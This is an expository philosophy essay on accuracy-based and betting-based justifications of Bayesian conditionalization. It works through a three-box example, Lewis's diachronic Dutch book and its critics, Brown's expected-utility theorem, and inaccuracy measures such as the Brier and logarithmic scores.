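# Accuracy arguments for conditionalization: must a rational believer update by conditional probability?

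## Credences, evidence and what conditionalization requires

Conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to new evidence. Under this rule, someone who learns E, and nothing more, should afterwards be exactly as confident in any claim A as she was beforehand in A on the supposition that E. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, quotes an early statement of the rule from an essay by Frank Ramsey published in 1931. The rule belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which studies how confident a person ought to be in various claims and how that confidence ought to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians now consider it one of their subject's two core norms, the other being that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Accuracy arguments try to derive conditionalization from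 the aim of having beliefs close to the truth, without appealing to money or bets.

### Three boxes

A prize is in one of three boxes, and you think each box equally likely to hold it. Someone is about to tell you whether the prize is in box 3, and nothing else. If the answer is no, conditionalization requires your credence that the prize is in box 1 to be 1/2. Suppose you plan to adopt a credence of 3/4 instead.

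The example needs only three worlds, where a world is a possibility that settles every claim under consideration as true or false. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the prize is in box 1 or box 2" is a set of two worlds. Three worlds yield eight propositions, including one that is true in every world and one that is true in none. A credence function c assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 that represents your confidence in it.

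So far, you could have credence 1/3 in each box and 9/10 in "box 1 or box 2". The norm called probabilism forbids this. It requires that no credence be negative, that the proposition true in every world get credence 1, and that when A and B cannot both be true, your credence in "A or B" be the sum of your credences in A and in B. So if you have 1/3 in each box, you must have 2/3 in "box 1 or box 2".

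The conditional credence in A given E is the share of your credence in E that also falls on A:

c(A | E) = c(A and E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is greater than 0.

The conditional probability of box 1 given "box 1 or box 2" is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that you can also get this result by setting the credence of every world the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplying the rest by a common factor, here 3/2, so that they sum to 1. The multiplication preserves the ratios among the surviving worlds. This has some appeal, because the news about box 3 is equally compatible with boxes 1 and 2 and seems to favour neither, so it seems to give you no reason to stop thinking them equally likely. Your plan, however, turns even odds into three to one.

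The phrase "and nothing more" matters because other evidence can change your credences without making you certain of anything else. Suppose that as box 3 is opened and you see that it is empty, you also hear a faint rattle from box 1. "Box 1 or box 2" is still the strongest proposition of which you have become certain, but if you set your credence in box 1 to 1/2, you would be ignoring the rattle. Rescorla gives a similar case, in which a person becomes certain that a vase is blue or green and at the same moment becomes much more confident that it is green. He proposes applying the rule only where the new certainty in E accounts for the whole change of credence, as it does by stipulation in the original three-box example.

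### Plans and the equation that defines the rule

An evidence partition is the set of propositions you might learn, exactly one of which is true. Yours has two members, "box 1 or box 2" and "box 3". Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, lists the assumptions behind this description of evidence: you learn a proposition with certainty, the propositions you might learn form a partition, and you already had a credence in each of them. Some philosophers deny that all learning fits these assumptions. Pettigrew replies that some of it plainly does, as when you step on a digital scale or ask an expert a yes-or-no question, and that a doubter can restrict the arguments to such cases.

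An updating plan assigns to each member of the partition the credence function you will adopt on learning it. A strategy consists of a prior credence function and an updating plan. Two strategies for the boxes have the same prior, but their plans differ for one member of the partition.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conditionalizing plan, on learning "box 1 or box 2" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
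| Rival plan, on learning "box 1 or box 2" | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both plans, on learning "box 3" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A plan in this sense fixes a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew points out that this is a substantive assumption and that the standard arguments for conditionalization all rely on it. A looser rule might permit either credences of 3/4 in box 1 and 1/4 in box 2, or the reverse, without settling which you adopt. Many Bayesians let a person start from almost any prior that obeys the axioms, and it is not obvious why they should allow so much latitude at the start and none later.

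Write a_E for the credence function that the plan assigns to evidence E. The plan conditionalizes on the prior c when, for every proposition A and every E in the partition,

c(A and E) = c(E) × a_E(A).

If A is "box 1" and E is "box 1 or box 2", the left side of the equation is 1/3. With the conditionalizing plan, the right side is 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. With the rival plan, the right side is 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/2, so the equation fails.

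If c(E) is above 0, you can divide both sides by it and recover the ratio formula, so the equation determines the planned credences. If c(E) is 0, the equation places no constraint on them. Suppose you began certain that box 3 was empty, with credence 1/2 in each of the other two boxes. For the evidence "box 3", the equation becomes 0 = 0 × a_E(A), which every number satisfies, whatever A is. You could plan to become certain that the prize is in box 1 on learning that it is in box 3, and your plan would still be a conditionalizing one. Nielsen (2021) observes in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* that the planned credences would not even have to obey the axioms of probability.

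Forbidding credence 0 in anything that might be true is a problematic way to close the gap, because conditionalization itself produces zeros. Once you learn that the prize is in box 1 or box 2, your credence in box 3 is 0. Zeros can also seem reasonable when there are infinitely many possibilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. She then has credence 0 that the coin is exactly fair, yet it makes sense for her to have credence 1/2 in heads on the supposition that it is. For this sort of reason, Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi took conditional credences as basic and required that the credence in E given E always be 1. A weaker fix requires only that a plan give no credence to worlds that the evidence excludes. Nielsen calls such plans Blackwell plans, and they matter later because a published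 proof about conditionalization went wrong on this point.

### Planning to update and actually updating

The equation constrains a plan you have now, before anyone tells you anything about box 3. But people also use "conditionalization" for a norm on what happens afterwards. Pettigrew calls the two norms Plan Conditionalization and Actual Conditionalization. Plan Conditionalization concerns your state at a single time, while Actual Conditionalization relates your credences at two times. It says that if your prior was c and you have learned E, your credences should now be c given E.

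You can satisfy either norm while violating the other. You might correctly plan to have a credence of 1/2 if box 3 turns out to be empty, but end up at 3/4 when it does. Or you might hold the rival plan and learn that the prize is in box 3. Your credence in box 3 then rises to 1, as it should, so your actual change of belief is correct even though your plan was defective for a case that never arose.

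An argument about plans does not by itself establish how a rational person must actually change her beliefs. It needs a further premise, for instance that a rational person carries out her plan unless something happens that she had not allowed for. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, call the available premises controversial. According to the entry *Conditionalization*, written for the third edition of *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, the older argument from betting also supports at most a norm to plan to conditionalize on a particular partition. Some accuracy arguments are likewise limited to plans, while others are meant to cover actual changes of belief.

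If the norm governs actual changes in credence, it is very demanding. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, argues that a believer must adopt the new credences the moment the evidence arrives, since it is hard to see what could be irrational about taking evidence into account at once. Meacham accepts that no human can do this and treats the rule as a description of ideal performance, comparable to a description of perfect tournament chess.

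"Plan" may also not be the right word for the state you are in before you learn the evidence. Pettigrew allows for a third norm, on how you are disposed to update, whatever you intend. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that the difference is serious, and that conditionalization is a good disposition but a bad plan. In her example, someone who likes to make your beliefs come true is choosing a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She will buy the red one if you believe the pet is red, buy the spotted one if you believe it is spotted, and toss a coin if you stay neutral. You learn that the pet is a salamander. The sensible response seems to be a credence of 1/2 in red. But we ordinarily judge a plan by the results of carrying it out, and a plan to become certain of red is sure to end in a true belief, while the neutral plan leaves you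 with a credence of only 1/2 in the truth.

Horowitz's example depends on your belief influencing the fact it is about. Your beliefs about the boxes don't affect where the prize is, so the plan and the disposition get the same assessment there. Pettigrew and Briggs note that the principle their own argument relies on is uncontroversial only where the options do not affect which world is actual. Horowitz's case is a good reason to remember that restriction, but a weaker reason to stop talking about plans in the cases that satisfy it.

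### Two ways to read "if you have this prior"

Suppose you have credence 1/3 in each box and hold the rival plan. On the narrow-scope reading, you ought to plan on 1/2 because you have that prior. On the wide-scope reading, you ought not to combine that prior with the rival plan, but you could change either one. You could change the plan to 1/2, or you could keep the plan and change the prior to 1/2 in box 1, 1/6 in box 2 and 1/3 in box 3, since 1/2 divided by 2/3 is 3/4.

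Meacham writes the distinction using an operator O, which means "it ought to be that". Let A be the condition that you have a certain prior and receive certain evidence, and C that you respond by conditionalizing. The narrow-scope norm is A → O(C), and the wide-scope norm is O(A → C). He is writing about actual changes of belief, but the same two readings apply to plans.

Defenders of narrow scope complain that the wide-scope norm treats fitting your response to your prior and fitting your prior to your response as equally good ways of complying, when surely only the first is updating. Meacham's objection to narrow scope concerns people whose priors were already irrational. Suppose the organisers placed the prize by a lottery, and you know that the chances for the three boxes were 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, but you have ignored this and put 1/3 in each box. Box 3 turns out to be empty. The narrow-scope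 norm requires you to move to 1/2 in box 1, although everything you know about the lottery supports 3/4. The wide-scope norm doesn't require this, because you can also comply by giving up your prior, as you ought to.

This seems to me-independent of any taste in logic, a real cost of the narrow reading, though its size depends on timing.

Meacham proves that the two readings coincide for actual changes of belief if nobody can alter the past, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, and the evidence arrives some time before the new credences are required. Under these assumptions, you can no longer change your prior or your evidence when the new credences are required, so conditionalizing is the only way to avoid the forbidden combination. Meacham rejects the assumption of a delay, so the readings remain distinct on his view. The issue hardly arises for plans, because you hold the prior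 and the plan at the same time and can revise either.

Pettigrew and Briggs tie the scope of the norm to what is wrong with violating it. If the rival plan is merely unreasonable, a poor choice given your prior, the natural norm is narrow-scope. If the prior and the plan are inconsistent with each other, the natural norm is wide-scope, since inconsistency is a defect of the combination. Nielsen states a stronger wide-scope norm, which requires you to have both a prior that obeys the probability axioms and a plan that conditionalizes on it.

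### What a justification has to show

Pettigrew and Briggs describe conditionalization as widely accepted, but the reasons for it as still in dispute. The rival plan shows why those reasons are hard to find. Your prior obeys the axioms of probability, and so do the credences 3/4, 1/4 and 0 that you plan to adopt, so probabilism, applied to each time separately, does not rule out the plan. Objecting that the plan changes the ratio between your credences in boxes 1 and 2 assumes that you must preserve that ratio, which is the point at issue. And if the prize is in fact in box 1, the rival plan will leave you closer to the truth than conditionalization would.

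To justify conditionalization, we therefore have to identify a fault in combining this prior with this plan. The fault must either be present no matter where the prize is or be one you can recognise from your own prior. We also have to show that every other departure from the rule has the same fault and that conditionalizing plans do not. David Lewis looked for the fault in the bets that such a person would accept.

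## Lewis's question and the betting argument

*Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999) began as a 1972 course handout that Lewis did not plan to publish. He believed that its argument was well known but could not find it in print, although Hilary Putnam had alluded to something like it in 1967, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller presented the argument, with Lewis's permission and full acknowledgement, in a 1973 article, *Conditionalization and Observation*, which became the standard source. Lewis eventually published the handout because it explained why you should conditionalize on the whole of your new evidence, no more and no less, a question that still troubled some of Teller's readers.

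The handout's main question is why it would be irrational to respond to experience other than by conditionalizing. Lewis answers that a bookmaker who knows no more than you do could exploit you. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which you would accept at your own prices, that together lose you money however things turn out. Lewis's Dutch book is diachronic, meaning the bookmaker offers some of the bets before the evidence arrives and some after.

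### What the argument assumes

Lewis starts with a person who has an updating plan and a prior that obeys the probability axioms. Her evidence partition describes in full detail every course of experience she might have before a later time. She is "severely idealized" and is never mistaken about what her evidence is.

Two further assumptions connect her credences with bets. First, her credence in a proposition is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Second, if she would accept each of several transactions on its own, she would also accept them all together, and at any multiple of the stakes. Real people are often reluctant to bet large sums, so it is best to think of the sums as small.

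The last assumption is that the bookmaker never uses information you lack. He knows your prior and your plan, and he learns which member of the partition is true when you do. Without this restriction the argument would fail, because anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent. If you have conditionalized and have credence 1/2 in box 1, but the bookmaker has already seen the prize there, he can buy a bet on box 1 from you for 0.50 and collect 1, even though you have done nothing wrong.

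Lewis answers the question about total evidence in the same way. The bookmaker would have to know more than you to punish you for failing to conditionalize on something more specific than your evidence. If a proposition overlaps several members of the partition, there may be no single credence function you would adopt if it turned out true, so the bookmaker has to consider those members separately.

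### The book against the three-box plan

To exploit the rival plan, the bookmaker first buys a bet from you for 0.50. The bet pays 1 if the prize is in box 1, but if the prize is in box 3, the bet is called off and you refund the price. You think 0.50 is fair because your credence that the prize is in box 1, given that box 3 is empty, is 1/2.

You need no special attitude to conditional bets to agree to this, because two ordinary bets have the same effect. You sell a bet that pays 1 if the prize is in box 1, for 1/3, and a bet that pays 0.50 if it is in box 3, for 1/6. You receive 0.50 altogether, and if the prize is in box 3 you hand the 0.50 back. The construction works for any A and E. If x is your conditional credence c(A | E), you sell a bet of 1 on "A and E" and a bet of x on "not E", and the prices add up to

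c(A and E) + x(1 − c(E)) = x,

since c(A and E) = x × c(E).

The bookmaker also sells you a side bet for 1/6 that pays 0.25 if the prize is not in box 3. You also consider this price fair, since 2/3 of 0.25 is 1/6. Then you both learn whether the prize is in box 3. If it is not, your credence in box 1 rises to 3/4, and you buy back the bet on box 1 for 0.75.

| Your gain or loss | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
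|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the conditional bet for 0.50 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Buying it back for 0.75 | +1/4 | −3/4 | no trade |
| Side bet | +1/12 | +1/12 | −1/6 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Lewis's own version has no side bet, so you lose 0.25 if box 3 is empty and break even otherwise. He describes this as a risk of loss with no compensating chance of gain. With the side bet, you lose the same smaller amount in every world. For a bet of 1, this guaranteed loss is the gap between your planned credence and your conditional credence, multiplied by your prior credence in the evidence, which here is 1/4 × 2/3. The loss approaches 0 as c(E) does, and when c(E) is 0, the equation that defines conditionalization no longer constrains the plan. If your planned credence were too low instead of too high, the bookmaker would sell first and buy later.

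The argument would not favor conditionalization if conditionalizers could be exploited in the same way, but they cannot be. Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, notes that Lewis's result can be strengthened, so that a strategy is safe from such books if and only if the prior obeys the axioms and the plan conditionalizes on it.

### Whether losing money is a fault in belief

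Lewis agrees that bookmakers of this kind are rare and that you could refuse to deal with one. He says the problem is that you have contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, not that you might lose money. Selling the conditional bet now has the same payoffs, in every world, as waiting and selling a bet on box 1 only if box 3 is empty. You value the conditional bet at 0.50, but your plan commits you to a price of 0.75 for the later bet.

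Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks that even this misplaces the fault if it amounts to an inconsistency in your preferences. If people with beliefs but no preferences were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something would be wrong with their beliefs, and it would be far-fetched to attribute the problem to the bets they would make if they acquired preferences.

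He proposes instead that a credence "sanctions" certain prices as fair, other things being equal, whether or not you are disposed to trade at them. If someone can work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss at a set of prices, something is wrong with those prices, and so with any beliefs that sanction them all. The bets only reveal the fault. This plausibly explains what is wrong with credences that violate the probability axioms at a single time. The Dutch book against the rival plan is harder to interpret this way, because your prior sanctions only some of the prices.

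### Disagreeing with your later self

The price of 0.50 comes from your present credences, and 0.75 from credences you don't yet have. Suppose box 3 is empty, you have credence 1/2 in box 1, and your sister has 3/4. A bookmaker can buy a bet on box 1 from you for 0.50 and sell it to her for 0.75. Together you and your sister are certain to lose 0.25, but this shows only that you disagree. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), Christensen asked why disagreement between one person's earlier and later selves should be any worse.

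Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply that the book targets the combination of your prior and your commitment to revise it in a certain way, both of which you have from the start. Christensen accepts that this is the better target, but he points out that the bookmaker then has no reason to wait. If your commitment already makes 0.75 an acceptable price, he can offer you both trades today, so that you sell the conditional bet for 0.50 and buy it back for 0.75. With the side bet added, you again lose 1/6 in every world. This version also has the advantage of working even if you never learn the truth about box 3.

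The argument depends on your plan justifying the higher price now, and not every plan would. Christensen imagines that if he heard a friend was trying to quit smoking, he would feel sure the friend would succeed. He might still see no reason today to bet on the friend at long odds. A plan adopted for a reward doesn't justify such bets either. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes a being who grants eternal bliss to anyone certain that pigs can fly, and a drug that produces this certainty. You might sensibly plan to take the drug, but you wouldn't bet on flying pigs beforehand.

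So you have to hold the plan because you regard 3/4 as the reasonable credence on that evidence. Christensen admits that he has no precise account of this kind of endorsement. He also doubts that "inconsistency" is quite the right word for the resulting fault, since a commitment to a rule is not a belief. It may be better to say that the rule does not fit your credences.

He also suggests treating the endorsement as a belief. Suppose that endorsing the rival plan means now having a credence of 3/4 in box 1 on the supposition that you become certain only that box 3 is empty. You also have a credence of 1/2 in box 1 on the supposition that box 3 is empty. If you are sure to become certain of only this exactly when it is true, the two suppositions are true in the same worlds, so your present credences conflict. The fault is now entirely in your beliefs, but the argument again depends on an assumption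 about what you will learn.

The comparison with your sister remains a serious objection to using the Dutch book to show that an actual change of credence was irrational. It is a much weaker objection to an argument about plans, provided you endorse the plan in the way Christensen describes.

### Refusing the first bet

Maher, following Isaac Levi, thinks a careful person would avoid the loss. At the start, you can foresee that if you sell the conditional bet for 0.50, you will buy it back for 0.75 whenever box 3 is empty. Selling it therefore has an expected loss of 1/6, so you decline. Maher compares the later trade to a tax. A bet at even odds is no longer fair if you know you will owe tax on your winnings, and turning it down doesn't show that you have changed your mind about the odds.

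Looking ahead saves you money, but it means treating your own future opinion as a cost. If you thought 3/4 would be the reasonable credence, it is hard to see why you should regard acting on it that way. Looking ahead also doesn't help when the bookmaker offers all the bets at once, as in Christensen's version. You would have to deny that your plan sanctions paying 0.75 today, and so deny that you endorse the plan.

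Maher's main target is a similar argument for the principle of Reflection, which says that your credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence r in it, should be r. This principle has implausible consequences. If you know that ten drinks would make you certain you could drive safely, Reflection requires you to be certain now that you could drive safely after ten drinks. Yet there is a diachronic book against anyone who sensibly violates Reflection in this way. Such books may therefore be a bad test of rationality. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses this worry and rejects one proposed way to keep Lewis's argument while discarding the one for Reflection.

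*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that a Dutch book against someone who violates Reflection works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to her credences, while people who follow a rule other than conditionalization are open to a sure loss even without that access. If that is right, the failure of the Dutch book argument for Reflection is no reason to give up Lewis's argument for conditionalization.

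### People who have no plan

The bookmaker also needs to know which way you will depart from conditionalization. If he buys the conditional bet for 0.50 expecting you to move to 3/4, and you move to 1/4 instead, he can sell it back to you for only 0.25. Lewis credits this objection to D. Kaplan, then a student at Princeton, and to Gilbert Harman. Lewis grants that if you don't know what you will do, the bookmaker must know more than you do to be sure of a profit, but he replies that being unable to tell how a course of experience would change your beliefs is also irrational, in a different way.

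Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, accepts the Dutch book but rejects the reply. In his example, Peter is about to watch a series of tosses and has ten equally probable hypotheses about the chance of an "ace". After four aces, conditionalization would give him a credence of about 0.87 in a fifth. A preacher persuades him to add a bonus for hypotheses that explain the run well, which raises that credence to 0.9. A friend sells Peter three bets for $1,371.72, buys one back if the first four tosses are all aces, and pays out $1,300 in total whatever happens. Peter therefore loses $71.72, which matches the formula for the guaranteed loss with a stake of $10,000.

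Van Fraassen concludes that anyone who commits in advance to a rule for responding to such evidence must choose conditionalization. But he sees nothing irrational in a person who says she will make up her mind when the time comes and expects to do so sensibly. Objecting that a sensible person would already have a rule assumes the point in dispute.

He seems to be right. Lewis's "different kind" of irrationality needs an argument of its own, and the book doesn't supply one. Lewis's ideal subject knows in advance what she would believe, but Lewis warns the rest of us against imitating her too closely. He thinks that if you discover an overlooked hypothesis that is better than all its rivals, you would be wise to shift some credence to it, although this is not conditionalizing on new experience.

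However, lacking a complete plan does not always protect you from a sure loss. Suppose you know only that your new credence will fall between 0.7 and 0.8, and your conditional credence lies outside that range. The bookmaker then knows in which direction you will depart from it, and can still guarantee that you lose. The people who avoid this are those whose new credence might fall on either side of their conditional credence. Pettigrew, in *A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization*, calls the assumption that excludes them "deterministic updating" and considers it unwarranted.

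### Brown's theorem

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, gave a practical argument for conditionalization that doesn't rely on a sure loss. Suppose that after the evidence arrives you will pick, from a menu of options, whichever has the highest expected utility by your new credences, breaking ties in some fixed way. The value of an updating plan at a world is then the utility, at that world, of the option the plan would lead you to pick. Brown proved that, whatever the menu, no plan has a higher expected value by your prior than conditionalizing.

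Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof. Let o* be the option you would pick after conditionalizing on E, and o the option the rival plan would lead you to pick. Write U(o, w) for the utility of o at world w. Since o* is best by the credences c(w | E),

Σ c(w | E) U(o*, w) ≥ Σ c(w | E) U(o, w),

where the sums run over the worlds in E. Multiply both sides by c(E), which turns each c(w | E) into c(w), and add up the results for every member of the partition. The left side is now the expected utility of conditionalizing, by the lights of your prior, and the right side is that of the rival plan.

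Often the two plans do equally well. Suppose that, once box 3 is ruled out, someone offers you a bet that pays 1 on box 1. At a price of 0.40, you will buy it whether your credence is 1/2, as conditionalizing requires, or 3/4, as the rival plan requires. At 0.60, you will buy it only if you have followed the rival plan. By your prior, that purchase gains 0.40 with probability 1/3 and loses 0.60 with probability 1/3, an average loss of 1/15, while conditionalizers decline the bet and lose nothing. Pettigrew and Briggs report the general result that, for every plan that doesn't conditionalize, there is some menu of bets on which its expected payoff, by the prior, is strictly lower than that of conditionalizing.

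In this example you come out ahead if the prize is in box 1. The rival plan is a poor choice by the standards of your prior, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The theorem also assumes that credences affect utility only through the choices they lead to, which excludes cases where a belief itself brings happiness, such as the bliss of believing in flying pigs. As Maher observes, it covers only cases in which each piece of evidence would lead you to one credence function that you can identify beforehand, so Brown's argument, like Lewis's, doesn't apply to people who have no plan.

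Maher adds a case in which accepting a violation of conditionalization is the best you can do. You can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. A man called Persi has a 90 percent chance of knowing how the coin will land, but he is so persuasive that you would become certain of whatever he told you. Listening to him is worth 70 cents on average, and staying away is worth nothing. Conditionalizing on his testimony would have led you to the same bet, so the gain comes from what he knows and your excess certainty adds nothing to it.

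### Why look beyond bets

Brown's theorem makes the case against the rival plan depend on the choices you might face. If you never face a choice on which credences of 1/2 and 3/4 recommend different options, you lose nothing by following the plan. It still seems the wrong way to respond to the news about box 3, even for someone who only wants to know where the prize is. Christensen's reading of Dutch books partly explains this, but it relies on an intuition about which prices a plan sanctions, and he considers that intuition less obvious than the corresponding intuition about credences.

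In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) complain that no existing justification directly addressed the idea that an updating rule is epistemically rational if you can reasonably expect it to have good epistemic results. Their argument uses accuracy where Brown's uses utility, much as the later dominance argument by Pettigrew and Briggs uses accuracy where Lewis's uses money.

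Van Fraassen's story about Peter already contains a test of this sort, which he takes from Bruno de Finetti. You announce a credence q in an event and receive a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. Peter uses his conditional credence of 0.87 in a fifth ace to calculate his expected penalty, which is about 0.1131 if he announces 0.87 and 0.114 if he announces the 0.9 that the preacher's rule prescribes. The test involves no bookmaker, and the penalty depends only on how far the announced credence is from the truth.

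## How the inaccuracy of credences is measured

An inaccuracy measure extends de Finetti's penalty from a single credence to all your credences together. It is a function I that takes a credence function c and a world w and returns a number I(c, w), which is at least 0 and may be infinite, with lower numbers being better. *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) explains this number as a distance from c to the ideal credence function at w, which assigns 1 to every proposition true at w and 0 to every proposition false there. The closer your credences are to this ideal, the better they are from a purely epistemic point of view.

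### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write v_w(A) for the truth value of A at w, which is 1 if A is true there and 0 if A is false. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between truth values and credences:

I(c, w) = Σ (v_w(A) − c(A))²,

where the sum runs over all propositions A. The logarithmic score depends only on your credence in the actual world:

I(c, w) = −ln c(w).

Suppose you have learned that box 3 is empty. The table gives both scores for the credences that conditionalization requires and for those of the rival plan. For simplicity, the Brier scores cover only the three propositions that name a single box. Including all eight propositions would double the scores, because the negation of each of these three adds the same amount as the proposition itself.

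| Credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Brier, prize in box 1 | Brier, prize in box 2 | Log, prize in box 1 | Log, prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

If you give a true proposition credence 0, the Brier score adds 1 to your total inaccuracy, while the logarithmic score for the actual world becomes infinite.

Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* that the logarithmic score also gives a perfect score of 0 to someone who has credence 1 in every world at once. The score therefore works only for comparing credence functions that already obey the probability axioms. One repair is to score each proposition separately, with a penalty of −ln x for credence x in a truth and −ln(1 − x) for credence x in a falsehood, and add the penalties.

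Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that only quadratic measures such as the Brier score are legitimate, but Levinstein argues against the Brier score. Many accuracy arguments do not require settling this disagreement, because they assume only that the measure satisfies certain general conditions.

### Four conditions on a measure

Nielsen lists the four usual conditions on inaccuracy measures. One is separability, also called additivity, which requires the inaccuracy of a credence function to be the sum of the inaccuracies of its individual credences. This excludes any reward for how your credences fit together, such as a bonus for getting everything right. Pettigrew once defended the condition by arguing that a credence function is merely a collection of separate attitudes, but he now doubts it. For instance, one might think it more accurate to be equally confident in two propositions that have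 the same truth value.

Continuity requires a small change in a credence to make only a small change in inaccuracy, so it rules out thresholds where inaccuracy jumps. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, suggests that on a question as central as whether life has meaning, there might be a sudden gain when your credence in the truth passes 1/2. The logarithmic penalty can be infinite, but it still satisfies continuity because it rises towards infinity without a jump.

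Extensionality makes the inaccuracy of a credence depend only on its size and on whether the proposition is true. So you can't count a mistake about physics as worse than an equally large mistake about trivia, or give credit for confidence in a false hypothesis that is close to the truth. Some versions of the theorems relax this condition by weighting propositions differently.

The last condition, strict propriety, concerns expected inaccuracy, the average of a credence function's inaccuracy over all worlds, weighted by someone's credences in those worlds. If c obeys the probability axioms and c′ is any other credence function, strict propriety requires that

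Σ c(w) I(c, w) < Σ c(w) I(c′, w).

In other words, anyone with probabilistic credences expects them to be more accurate than any particular alternative. This requirement excludes some measures that look natural.

### Propriety at work

Suppose your credence in rain is p, and you want to know how inaccurate a credence of x would be. For a single proposition the Brier score is just de Finetti's penalty, so the penalty you expect is

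p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and (x − p)² is smallest when x = p, so you expect a lower penalty from your own credence than from any other. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with p = 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.2425 for a credence of 0.65.

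If we replace squared distance with plain distance, the penalty is 1 − x if it rains and x if it doesn't. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 0.2x, which falls as x rises. It is 0.48 for your own credence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a credence of 1. If this were the right measure, anyone who thought rain slightly more likely than not would expect to be more accurate by becoming certain of it.

Plain distance does satisfy a weaker condition called truth-directedness, under which moving a credence closer to the truth always reduces inaccuracy. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) describes truth-directedness as a much more plausible condition on a measure of accuracy than strict propriety. For a single proposition, strict propriety entails truth-directedness, but plain distance shows that the converse fails, so strict propriety needs its own defence.

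### Dominance and the theorem for probabilism

Suppose you have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Your Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.50. A lower score means greater accuracy, so the second pair is more accurate in either case.

One credence function strongly dominates another if it is less inaccurate at every world. It weakly dominates the other if it is nowhere more inaccurate and somewhere less. Predd and colleagues proved a general theorem for measures that satisfy all four conditions:

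- If c violates the probability axioms, some credence function that obeys them strongly dominates c.
- If c obeys the axioms, no credence function even weakly dominates it.

The second part follows from strict propriety. If some alternative were at least as accurate as c at every world, c would assign it an expected inaccuracy no higher than c's own, which strict propriety rules out.

The first part can be proved geometrically. The three-box example began with incoherent credences of 1/3 in each box but 9/10 in "box 1 or box 2". These four numbers are the coordinates of a point. Each world also has a point, whose coordinates are the truth values of the four propositions. De Finetti showed that credences obey the axioms exactly when their point is a weighted average of the worlds' points. The incoherent credences lie outside the region these averages fill, and the nearest point inside it is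 closer to every world than they are.

| Credences in box 1, box 2, box 3, and "box 1 or box 2" | Brier score, prize in box 1 or 2 | Brier score, prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0.9 | 0.677 | 1.477 |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.24, 0.76 | 0.644 | 1.444 |

The improvement is about 0.033 in every world, which is the squared distance between the two points. For other measures, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance that can be built from any continuous, strictly proper way of scoring single credences. Let f be the incoherent point, g the nearest coherent one, and y the point for any world. Then

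d(y, g) ≤ d(y, f) − d(g, f).

Since d(g, f) is greater than 0, moving from f to g reduces inaccuracy whichever world is actual.

### The common form of accuracy arguments

Accuracy arguments have three premises, as Pettigrew explains. One sets the conditions for a legitimate inaccuracy measure, another links inaccuracy to irrationality, and the third is a mathematical theorem. The first two are needed because a theorem about distances doesn't by itself make anyone irrational. James Joyce argued this way for probabilism in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), using dominance as the link. Arguments for conditionalization have the same form but apply it to updating plans or whole strategies.

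The simplest link between dominance and irrationality would be that strongly dominated credences are irrational. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, follows Pettigrew in adopting a more cautious principle, which also requires that the dominating alternative not be even weakly dominated itself. This requirement matters when every option is worse than some other. For example, if you can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, a larger number would always have been better, but it seems wrong to call every choice irrational. The theorem meets the requirement because the alternative it supplies obeys the axioms, so nothing dominates it.

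Kelley also identifies an unstated assumption, that a legitimate measure exists for the credences in question. With finitely many propositions, the Brier score meets all four conditions. But if there are uncountably many worlds and you have a credence in every set of them, no measure with real or infinite values is strictly proper. There are then more probability functions than ways of assigning inaccuracies to worlds, so at least two probability functions must receive the same score at every world. Kelley therefore proposes assessing credences only within contexts where a legitimate measure exists.

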